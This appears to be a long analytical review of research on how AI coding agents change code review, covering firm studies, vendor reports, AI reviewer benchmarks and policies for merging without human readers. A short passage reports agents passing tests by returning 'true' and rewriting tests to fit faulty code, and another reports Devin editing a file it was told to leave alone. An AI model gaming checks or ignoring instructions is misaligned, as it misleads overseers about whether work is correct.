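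Maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, can set rules on whether contributors may use AI, whether they must disclose it and what a person must check. Few had done so for agents by mid-2025. Russo found a written policy in force in only 7 of 316 repositories, too few to test whether such rules work, but 169 had a file such as `AGENTS.md`, which tells agents how to work in the repository.

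One reason may be that most of this work didn't come from strangers. A maintainer has less need for a rule about an agent they launched themselves than about a stranger's 2,000-line change. In Russo's comparison, a project's owners or members launched 43.8 percent of agents' pull requests, and people with no formal link to the project launched only 3.7 percent. Russo couldn't identify who launched about a fifth of the pull requests, and almost all of those were Devin's.

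Some maintainers respond case by case. Nakashima and colleagues describe a project owner who criticized a change written by Claude Code, closed it and promised to "name and shame" such contributions with a "SLOP" label. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a maintainer of another project who told Devin not to edit a particular file, then had to repeat the instruction when the next version still changed it. That pull request was merged after several rounds of review. Much later, the same maintainer merged another of Devin's pull requests with little discussion.

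In 2026, GitHub added two optional settings that save maintainers work by removing a human check. One lets workflows run on Copilot's code without a person's approval, and the other lets an AI reviewer's approval count. Neither reduces the number of pull requests a project receives.

Russo suggests limits on how many pull requests agents can submit, rules that send their work through review, and merge queues for parts of the code that change often. Nobody has tested these in the projects he studied. A submission limit would protect reviewers' time most directly, but a limit that depends on recognizing agents would mainly affect those with visible bot accounts. A developer could avoid the limit by submitting the agent's pull request under their own name, and Codex and Claude Code already open pull requests under the developer's name.

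## How review time and effort change inside companies

Companies, unlike one-person projects, usually have a colleague who can review each change. Those reviews take longer at companies that adopt coding agents. The best evidence is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) that follows several hundred firms before and after adoption. In the paper's November version, adoption increases the number of pull requests by 35.7 percent and the time from submission to approval by 56.1 percent. Two engineering analytics vendors also report long delays, and one reports that more code is merged without review.

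### How the study compares firms

The data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track the work of engineering teams. The software combines usage data for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code with records from GitHub and similar systems, task trackers such as Jira, calendars, and personnel systems. This lets the researchers follow work from the first commit to the finished task, including work on private code.

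Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that have adopted agents with firms that haven't yet done so or never do. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to agents anything else that changed at the same time, such as a hiring freeze. Suppose Firm A adopts agents in March and its average review time rises from 20 to 32 hours. Over the same months, Firm B, which won't adopt until September, goes from 20 to 22 hours. Reviews were getting slower anyway, so the method subtracts Firm B's 2-hour increase from Firm A's 12-hour increase and estimates an effect of 10 hours. The method would still work if Firm B's reviews had always been slower than Firm A's, because it compares changes.

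The comparison is valid only if both firms would have followed the same trend without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the adoption date depends partly on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which varies for reasons unrelated to a firm's growth. But firms also have reasons for adopting when they do, and one that buys agents because it is starting a large rewrite would probably have had more pull requests, and harder ones, anyway.

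Some firms also set new output targets when they adopt agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that has been trying since mid-2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. If many firms do this, Chen and Stratton's estimates include the effect of the targets as well as that of the agents.

The study counts a whole firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use agents. It averages results over everyone's pull requests, so it doesn't show how long people take to review agents' code.

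Jellyfish had an interest in the subject because it sells tools for measuring what AI does for a company, and it calls the two economists its collaborators. Its staff checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content, and outside grants funded the research. Jellyfish's own *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports more favorable results, with pull requests increasing and cycle times falling from November 2025 to January 2026. Cycle time usually covers everything from coding to release, so it can fall even when reviews take longer, if coding time shrinks by more.

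### What changed after adoption

The paper has changed noticeably between versions. News coverage in October, including Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), described a version dated 4 August. Woodruff's newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes the version of 14 November.

| | August version | November version |
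|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No clear change | +13.7%, borderline |

The effects may be larger in the November version because its data run five months longer and so cover newer agents, or because the set of firms is different. The estimate for resolved issues is the least settled, since Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent in August and their later estimate is slightly above that limit. In both versions, finished work grows much less than the amount of code.

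In the November version, a pull request waits 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then takes 58.5 percent longer. The overall increase can be smaller than both because each is a separate estimate. More pull requests per reviewer would explain the longer wait. They could also explain part of the longer review, if it includes time spent waiting for a reviewer who is busy with other branches or for the author to make corrections.

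Chen and Stratton estimate that engineers' coding labor fell by 22.7 percent and their reviewing labor rose by 43.4 percent. With those changes, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 5 hours reviewing would spend about 15.5 hours coding and 7.2 hours reviewing.

Reviewing labor grew by 43.4 percent, slightly more than the number of pull requests, which grew by 35.7 percent. If the two estimates have the same basis, each pull request gets about 6 percent more reviewing labor than before (1.434 divided by 1.357). Most of the 56 percent increase in review time is therefore probably time spent waiting rather than reading.

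In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes also rose, from 13 to 25 percent. By a rough calculation from separate averages, a firm that used to handle 100 pull requests would now handle 123. Reviewers would request changes on about 31 of them, up from 13, so the number that passed without requested changes would rise only from 87 to 92.

### Why firms can't simply add reviewers

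Woodruff reports that the reviewer was already familiar with the code in 82.8 percent of reviews. He gives 17.2 percent as the figure for a randomly chosen reviewer, but the two numbers add up to 100, so the second may just be the share of reviews by people new to the code.

Familiarity with the code matters most for catching mistakes that the diff doesn't show, such as duplicating the online shop's rounding function. In the August version, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14 percent. But a newly hired engineer needs time to learn the system, and an engineer who lets agents write most of the code may learn it more slowly. So a company could have more reviewers but fewer who know any given part of the code well.

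Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years with a model of software production. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are better evidence of how much review limits output in the model than of what companies will produce.

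### Worse code or stricter rules

Reviewers requested more changes although pull requests didn't get larger, and Pipeline Mag concludes from this that agents' drafts need more repair. That is one possible explanation, and in Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of code as well as speed up writing it. Reviewers may also comment more on a change of the same size because they distrust AI-written code, or because the developer who submitted it can't explain it.

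Stricter approval rules could have the same effect. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that person had time to review the junior engineer's work about once a week. A pull request submitted the day after a review would wait about six days, even if it were flawless. The senior engineer might also request changes that an ordinary colleague would have let pass.

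The study's method counts such a rule as an effect of adopting agents, which is reasonable if the company wouldn't have made the rule otherwise. But in that case the longer reviews wouldn't be evidence that the code had become worse on average, because a few serious failures could have changed how the company treated all of it.

The account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common these rules are. A survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, suggests that formal standards are still unusual. In it, 14 percent of respondents said their organizations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

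Comparing agent-written and handwritten pull requests within the same firm would help separate the explanations. If both had become slower to review, the likely cause would be a longer queue. If reviewers requested more changes only on agents' work, the cause would be either the code or their attitude to it. The comparison would make it harder to rule out the effect of a policy that applied only to AI-generated code, so researchers would also need to know when each firm changed its approval rules.

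### Faros's much longer reviews

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) gives much larger figures. As teams went from low to high use of AI tools, median time in review rose by 441.5 percent, average time in review by 199.6 percent, and the median wait for a first review by 156.6 percent. A 441.5 percent increase would turn two hours in review into nearly 11.

Faros sells a platform for monitoring and controlling AI-assisted engineering. Its report, with analysis as of March 2026, covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams over about two years. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The report has no comparison group of teams that hadn't adopted the tools, so if the high-use quarters came later, as they usually would, the results also reflect everything else that changed in the meantime. Faros published only measures with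 a statistically significant link to AI use, so the report leaves out measures that didn't clearly change.

The review times come from work-management systems such as Jira, not from GitHub. They record how long a task has a status such as "in review", which can include time after the reviewer has finished if nobody updates the task. On teams with high AI use, each developer worked on 67.4 percent more pull requests a day. If developers with more open tasks are slower to update them, the data could overstate the increase in review time.

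Pull requests in Faros's data were also 51.3 percent larger on average, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size in their August version. Larger changes would take longer to read even if the quality of each line stayed the same. Fewer than 1 percent of Faros's pull requests came from agents that ran without a person starting them, so its report is mainly about developers who use AI to write code they submit themselves.

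Faros reports a 31.3 percent rise in pull requests merged without any review, by a person or an AI, and calls this its most urgent finding on code before merging. It doesn't give the starting level or make clear whether the figure refers to the number of these pull requests or their share of all merged pull requests. If the share started at 10 percent, a 31.3 percent rise in the share would bring it to about 13 percent. A 31.3 percent rise in the number would bring the share to only about 11.3 percent, because developers also merged 16.2 percent more pull requests overall.

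Faros has a commercial interest in showing that AI overwhelms companies that can't see or control what it does. It recommends giving agents more context and adding stricter checks before review, which fits what it sells. The delays may still be real, but Faros's interest is a reason to prefer Chen and Stratton's estimate of their size.

### LinearB's waiting pull requests

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares kinds of pull request rather than following the same teams over time. It uses 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams and separates those created by agents such as Devin, Copilot and Codex from those that developers wrote with or without AI help. The table converts the report's times from minutes to hours. Each value is a 75th percentile, so a quarter of pull requests were above it.

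| | Created by agents | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reviewer to start | 17.6 hours | 8.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Review, up to the merge | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Lines changed | 293 | 408 | 157 |

Agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as unassisted ones. LinearB suggests that they often have no clear owner to ask a colleague for a review, and that many contain low-priority work from the backlog. The long wait may therefore reflect how much people want the changes as well as how hard they are to review.

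In the table in LinearB's report, agents' pull requests took about 52 percent longer to review than unassisted ones. AI-assisted pull requests were reviewed about 23 percent faster than unassisted ones, although they tended to be much larger. Reviewers may have skimmed them, or developers may have already checked the code carefully and been able to answer questions quickly. LinearB's web page for the report says reviewers handle AI pull requests twice as fast once they start, but the table doesn't support this for agents' work.

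The review times may also leave out the most difficult cases. LinearB counts a review as finished when the pull request merges, and only 32.7 percent of AI pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4 percent of manual ones. If LinearB timed only merged pull requests, its figures exclude any that reviewers studied for a long time and then rejected.

LinearB sells tools that review code with AI, assign reviewers, and automate approvals, so it benefits when companies see slow human review as a problem. It does warn readers that its correlations don't establish causes.

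### Do reviewers read harder or wave changes through?

Woodruff had expected most teams to start approving code without reading it, but changed his mind after reading the November paper. Increases in comments, reviewing labor and requested changes are hard to reconcile with a general move toward careless approval. He also notes that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, though bug reports are a weak measure of what reviewers missed.

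The increase in comments is weaker evidence of human effort than it appears, because AI reviewers wrote some of them. Pipeline Mag reports that AI tools wrote 23.3 percent of review comments in the August version. If the 35 percent increase includes these comments, and almost none existed before, comments written by people would have risen by only about 4 percent per pull request. Faros reports a 25 percent increase but acknowledges that it can't separate people's comments from AI ones. The changes that reviewers requested and the added labor are better evidence of human effort, but labor per pull request rose only slightly.

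A company's reviews can also become more careful while more of its code goes unreviewed. Suppose a company used to merge 100 pull requests a month, 10 of them without review, and reviewers left an average of two comments on each of the others. After adopting agents, it merges 136 a month, with 18 unreviewed and an average of nearly three comments on each of the other 118. Someone who looked at only one of these changes could conclude either that reviewers were paying closer attention or that review was failing as a safeguard.

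The company's rules partly determine which problem appears. If every merge needs an approval, a shortage of reviewers leads to longer waits or hasty approvals, which still count as reviews. If approval is optional, developers can merge without one when reviewers are scarce. Woodruff suspects that companies paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. That may explain why their reviews look more thorough than those on public GitHub, where many agent pull requests merge within minutes. It doesn't explain why Chen and Stratton's results differ from Faros's, since both samples consist of companies with an analytics platform.

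Someone may have carefully read code that appears unreviewed. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out that when a developer reviews a change in a conversation with an agent, the pull request doesn't record that review. As more people work this way, the number of merges without a recorded review can rise even if people read just as much code. But the reader is then usually the person who gave the agent its task, so the company still loses a second person's judgment.

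Reading code more closely doesn't guarantee understanding it. In LeadDev's survey, only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In LinearB's separate survey of engineering leaders, one respondent said more code was reaching production through "rubber stamping". Such approvals would look like ordinary reviews in a company's records, though one response doesn't show how common they are.

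At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the evidence suggests that changes received more scrutiny on average, and that waiting time increased much more than work per change. It is weaker evidence of how carefully any particular change was reviewed. A company can shorten reviews by making changes smaller and tests better, or by letting people approve code they haven't read, and Woodruff notes that a dashboard of approval times would look the same in both cases. A company could tell the difference by planting known defects in pull requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with commands.

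## AI code review and merging without a human reader

When pull requests arrive faster than people can read them, a team can use AI code review, in which another model examines a finished pull request and writes comments or gives a verdict. The reviewing models in Codex and Claude Code instead check single actions before the agent takes them.

### How an AI reviewer works

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues gave each reviewing agent a pull request's title, description and diff, and a copy of the whole repository. The agents usually started with the diff and the project's history, then spent about three-quarters of their turns reading and searching code. They ran code in only 8 percent of turns, so they mostly predicted what a change would do instead of testing it. Each agent finished with a list of problems, the most serious first.

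When reviewing the online shop's invoice fix, such an agent might search for every place where the code rounds a price and comment that the new function duplicates an old one. The agent that wrote the fix can then act on the comment and push a new commit before any person looks at the change. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran a similar process on 465 agent-written pull requests. Four agents reviewed each change, and a fifth applied all their comments in one pass. The median maintainability score stayed the same, though the score doesn't measure whether the fixes removed bugs.

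Each project decides how much authority the AI reviewer has, which determines what happens when it makes a mistake:

| Role of the AI reviewer | If it misses a defect | If it objects to a correct change |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory comments | A human reviewer may still catch it | Someone reads the comment and dismisses it |
| Required check | A human reviewer may still catch it, if the project also requires one | The merge waits until someone overrides the check or changes the code |
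| Authority to merge | The defect enters the main version | The change goes to a person |

GitHub's optional setting that counts an AI reviewer's approval comes close to the arrangement in the last row. If a project turns it on and requires only one approval, nobody else has to read the change.

An AI reviewer's verdict can also omit problems that its comments describe. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that look right but may be wrong. In 163 reviews, the models named a specific problem with how the code worked but still passed the patch. A person reading the comments could have followed up on the problem, but an automated check would have registered only a pass.

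### What AI reviewers find and what they get wrong

Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, flagged the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, the February model, did so in 47.7 percent.

The reported 50 percent rate for human reviewers comes from how the test was built. In half of the pull requests, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, people found it only afterwards. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet. It therefore doesn't show that the agent finds more bugs than a careful person, though it does show that people and agents miss different ones. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2 percent of the bugs that had got past human reviewers, but missed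 about a fifth of those that human reviewers had caught.

Yang and colleagues report that the agents did up to 25.5 percent worse on 800 pull requests from two large private repositories. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in those pull requests were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects.

This test doesn't count false alarms, and Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request. Other measurements include the quality of the comments:

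| Source | Reviewer | Known problems found | Quality of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% useful |
| Butler | Greptile | 50.6% | 76.2% correct |

The second row comes from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). The best systems tested, which used older models such as GPT-5.2, found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist's comments were often useful but rarely about the defect, so a team that judged it by its comments alone would overrate it.

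The third row comes from *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026), a page by the company that makes Greptile. The benchmark is independent. It counts a comment as correct if the developer or their agent acts on it, according to *Stop “Vibe Merging”* (shmulc). By that standard, about one comment in four is a false alarm. The true share could be higher or lower, because developers can ignore a good comment or follow a bad one.

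Some apparent false alarms point to real bugs. In the test of Claude 5.5 models, 27 of the 232 rejections were of patches the researchers had labeled correct. Nine of these patches shared a defect with the project's official fix, so the reviewer may have been right to object.

A review comment may be correct but not worth acting on. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a system at Ericsson, where developers rated 96 percent of 206 findings correct but considered only 69 percent of the correct ones important enough to fix. About a third of all findings were therefore wrong or not important enough to fix.

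### Faster reviews without a smaller backlog

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Seventy-eight percent said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4 percent said it had made them worse. Sixty-eight percent said it had made their reviews faster.

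Yet people who used AI review more did not find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. This held for all four measures Newman and colleagues tried, including how often people used AI for review and how often they saw its comments. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

The interviews suggest that overload leads people to adopt AI review. One developer built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. If the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use AI, they could still have more trouble than their colleagues even if it helps them a lot. The survey therefore shows that AI review hasn't solved the problem for the people who use it, but not that it saves them no time.

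AI review comments also give reviewers more to read. Fifty-three percent of respondents said these comments were too long or complicated at least half the time, and 54 percent said AI missed important issues that often. Nearly half frequently worried that their own review was too shallow because they had relied on AI.

Kerner reports that in LeadDev's survey, 45 percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about either finding. Eighty-two percent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so many organizations must use both agent and human review.

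### Whether similar models miss the same bugs

An agent that misunderstood the shop's rounding rule when it wrote the fix may misunderstand it again when reviewing it. The evidence is mixed on whether using another company's model for the review solves this problem.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on programming problems. When Claude reviewed Codex's programs, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Codex did better reviewing its own programs, fixing 21 and breaking 6, although its own programs had more failures to fix. Review by a different model can therefore make code worse if that model is a weaker reviewer.

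Yang and colleagues compared merging three reviews by one model with merging reviews from three different models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3 percent of the bugs, averaged over the two halves of their test. Merging three of its reviews raised this to 60.8 percent, and merging reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8 percent, so using different models brought no clear advantage. Both methods cost about three and a half times as much as the single review.

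*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes a trial in which an engineer ran four AI review products on 146 pull requests. Of the places that drew a comment, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one product. The low overlap seems to favor using several products, but it doesn't show that each one found real bugs the others missed, because false alarms would rarely coincide either.

Some mistakes come from information that every model receives. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, all the models Yang and colleagues tested approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a code comment both described its intended behavior. A person could make the same mistake, but someone who knows how the feature should behave doesn't have to rely only on the author's description.

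### Deciding what people should read

Osmani calls review the highest-leverage skill in software now that agents can write a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph. A model can check code against its description, but it rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a company can't hold it responsible for an outage. Osmani leaves people to decide whether a change is worth making.

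Osmani thinks reviewers can no longer read every line and should check riskier changes more thoroughly. A change to a setting might need only an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payment code should get tests, two AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that system. On Osmani's own projects, Claude Code or Codex sorts incoming pull requests by risk. Osmani spends a few minutes on those that look safe, studies the others closely and decides what to merge.

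A dangerous change that the model labels as safe gets only those few minutes. Fixed rules can reduce this risk. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rules and database structures should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote them. Such a rule works even if no model recognizes the danger, but it misses dangerous changes in files that nobody listed.

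Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, puts more of the work on the developer who submits the change. The developer should understand its effects, test it and have agents look for bugs before opening the pull request. The description should then ask colleagues specific questions, such as whether a new default value could cause a failure. A developer with no questions can merge without further review if the team trusts its members and has good automated checks.

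Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey support the first part. From 14 measures that didn't depend on AI review, they most often chose self-review before submission as one of the two most helpful, though nobody measured whether it reduced defects. But code authors can only ask about problems they recognize. In the same survey, 49 percent said authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common, while 26 percent said they had become less common.

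CodeRabbit ships most of its low-risk changes without human review, but it tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review must send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves. This safeguard works only after someone has noticed a defect.

A team can also accept fewer changes, an option that software developer Armin Ronacher considers in *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026). In a growing queue, many changes become too outdated to merge. As an example of limiting changes, Ronacher cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9 percent of surveyed reviewers called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

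Closing these pull requests unread also discards good work and makes it harder for newcomers to earn trust. Osmani would instead refuse to review any change without a stated purpose, test output and proof that someone ran it. A newcomer can meet that standard, but an agent can also produce convincing versions of all three for a bad change. Neither rule limits trusted colleagues who submit too much. A company could cap the size or number of their pull requests, but it would lose some of the speed it adopted agents to gain.

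Ronacher doesn't settle on a limit. He also imagines machines writing and reviewing everything while people approve the results in the morning, but objects that people can't take responsibility for work they don't understand.

### Merging with no human reader

Some developers have already stopped relying on human review. The rise in unreviewed merges that Faros reported suggests this, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human-review rate among "fleet operators" fell below 30 percent. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for making this a deliberate policy, under which an AI reviewer's sign-off would be enough for most changes and people would decide only on high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. Monperrus argues that reviewers of agent-written code mostly approve whatever looks right, so mandatory human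 review delays every change without providing real assurance.

Requested changes increased at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which is evidence against that as a general description. Monperrus also expects human reviewers to add less as agents improve. That may happen, but in Yang and colleagues' test the best agent still missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Monperrus would reduce such misses by requiring several independent agents to agree, but this works less well if the agents have all read the same misleading description.

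*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the co-founder of the security software company StrongDM, gives the rules of an internal team: people must not write code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Willison had seen a demonstration before the company published its account.

StrongDM's team found that ordinary tests weren't enough. Agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true", and could rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team therefore uses scenarios, which describe what users should be able to do and are often stored outside the codebase. A model estimates how many of the program's runs through these scenarios would satisfy a user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

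Hidden scenarios would catch the agent that subtracts a cent only when the discount is 15 percent, if one of them used a 12 percent discount, but they wouldn't catch a duplicated rounding function that gives the right answers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests, and their reasons for requesting changes included poor code quality as well as broken functions.

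Messy code may be expensive even when only agents read it. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that agents used 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens to review and fix code for each additional point on a ten-point quality scale, though the study doesn't prove that better code caused the savings.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulations aren't ready for it. A company can still name someone responsible, but that person may never have seen the code. LeadDev's respondents disagreed on who should be responsible when agents write and review a change and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 percent the person who approved it. McCarthy's account gives no defect rates, so outsiders can't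 tell how well the method works.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a narrower policy, under which a system called RADAR can merge some changes without a person. RADAR excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules, and uses a separate model to estimate the risk of an incident. An AI reviewer must then rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10 and find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code. Approved changes from automated tools merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them. Some routine transformations that Meta has already vetted skip the AI review.

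RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the report. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed one-third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it reviews as well as people do. A fair test would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to a human reviewer and compare the results.

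A team that merges without human review can still have people read a random sample of changes afterwards, in line with Osmani's suggestion of spot checks. If people read 20 randomly chosen changes and find no serious defects, up to 14 percent of all changes could still have one, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean readings, the limit falls to 3 percent. Both figures assume that the readers notice every serious defect. Sampling can't stop a bad change from merging, but it can show whether the policy is letting too many through. Only 22 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations track the defects that users run into.

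## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that autocomplete, local agents and cloud agents together raised commits by about 180 percent but releases by only about 30 percent. They attribute the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, including review. Their data fit that explanation, but other causes could produce much of the same pattern.

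### How the study matches developers

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot use. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who showed no sign of using any of the tools and had been similarly active a year earlier. For example, a developer who started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025 would be matched with someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made about as many commits in the 11 weeks before that. As in Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms, the estimated effect is the adopter's percentage increase minus the match's.

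The researchers matched adopters with developers from the previous year because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving a trace on GitHub. Comparing adopters with these hidden users would have made the tools look less effective. But with matches from the previous year, anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of the tool.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a tool without AI that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers who adopted Docker were still making 23 percent more commits 21 to 30 weeks later. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the researchers treat 23 percent as an upper limit on the error from timing. The increase for local agents in the same weeks after adoption was 109 percent, too large for timing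 alone to explain.

These figures average each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely writes code counts as much as someone who writes a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent, but their combined output rises by 11 percent. With local agents, commits rose by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and 62 percent in the most active quarter. Total code output therefore grew by a smaller percentage than these averages.

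### From lines of code to releases

The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the other three.

| | Autocomplete | Local agents | Cloud agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
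| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No separate estimate | About 30% |

Demirer and colleagues report cumulative commit figures of about 40 percent for autocomplete, 140 percent with local agents added, and 180 percent with cloud agents as well. The autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study didn't follow one group of developers through all three tools.

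The sum for commits includes cloud agents' work, but the sum for releases has no separate entry for it, because a cloud agent can't publish a release itself and the researchers couldn't divide a project's releases between the agent's code and the developer's. Leaving out cloud agents' commits lowers the increase in commits to about 145 percent, still far above the 30 percent increase in releases.

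The release figures also cover far fewer people. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers needed developers whose projects had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was true in only about 12 percent of the agent adoptions they studied. The figures therefore leave out anyone whose first release came with an agent's help. The developers included may also differ from the rest, which could explain part of the gap between commits and releases.

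A release can also contain more code than before. The study counts each project at most once a week, regardless of how many releases it publishes or how large they are. If a project's pull requests grow by 65 percent and its releases by 20 percent, each release could contain over a third more pull requests on average. Some of the code that seems to go unreleased may therefore reach users in larger releases.

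Results varied widely between tools around the 20 percent average. Releases rose by 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code and 38 percent among those who adopted Copilot's cloud agent, but didn't clearly change among those who adopted Codex or Copilot's agent mode. Codex users made 94 percent more commits outside the agent's own pull requests, so more code didn't reliably lead to more releases.

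Even the 20 percent may overstate the effect of agents, because releases also rose by 12 percent after developers adopted Docker. The difference of about 8 percentage points could be due to chance.

### A model in which people limit the gain

Demirer and colleagues use a six-stage model to explain the pattern, with one stage for each row of the table. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work by people or AI. AI output counts only to the extent that people review it. For example, if an agent opens ten pull requests and a reviewer has three hours and can review two an hour, only six count. The amount that counts is min(a, φh), the smaller of what the AI produces (a) and what people can review, which is their time in hours (h) multiplied by the amount they can review per hour (φ).

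The researchers then ask what happens if AI speeds up one stage while the work available at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, so 2 means it doubles |
| θ | How much the next stage depends on that output, from 0 to 1; a 1 percent increase in the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's by about θ percent |
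| σ | The elasticity of substitution, or how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace work at the next one; near 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions |
| ρ | A number calculated from σ that determines how quickly the gains level off |

The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, and an agent doubles the amount of code, A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125. Adding 0.5 to half of that gives 0.5625, and raising this to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so the next stage's output rises by 21 percent. If the amount of code grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. More code alone can't raise the next stage's output by more than 26 percent, because people have no more time to work on it than before.

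The researchers' own estimate of θ is higher, about 0.75. With that value, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 43 percent, and unlimited code raises it by 59 percent. But code passes through five more stages before release, and each one absorbs part of the gain. Applying the formula five times shows that doubling the code raises releases by about 8 percent, and unlimited code raises them by about 9 percent.

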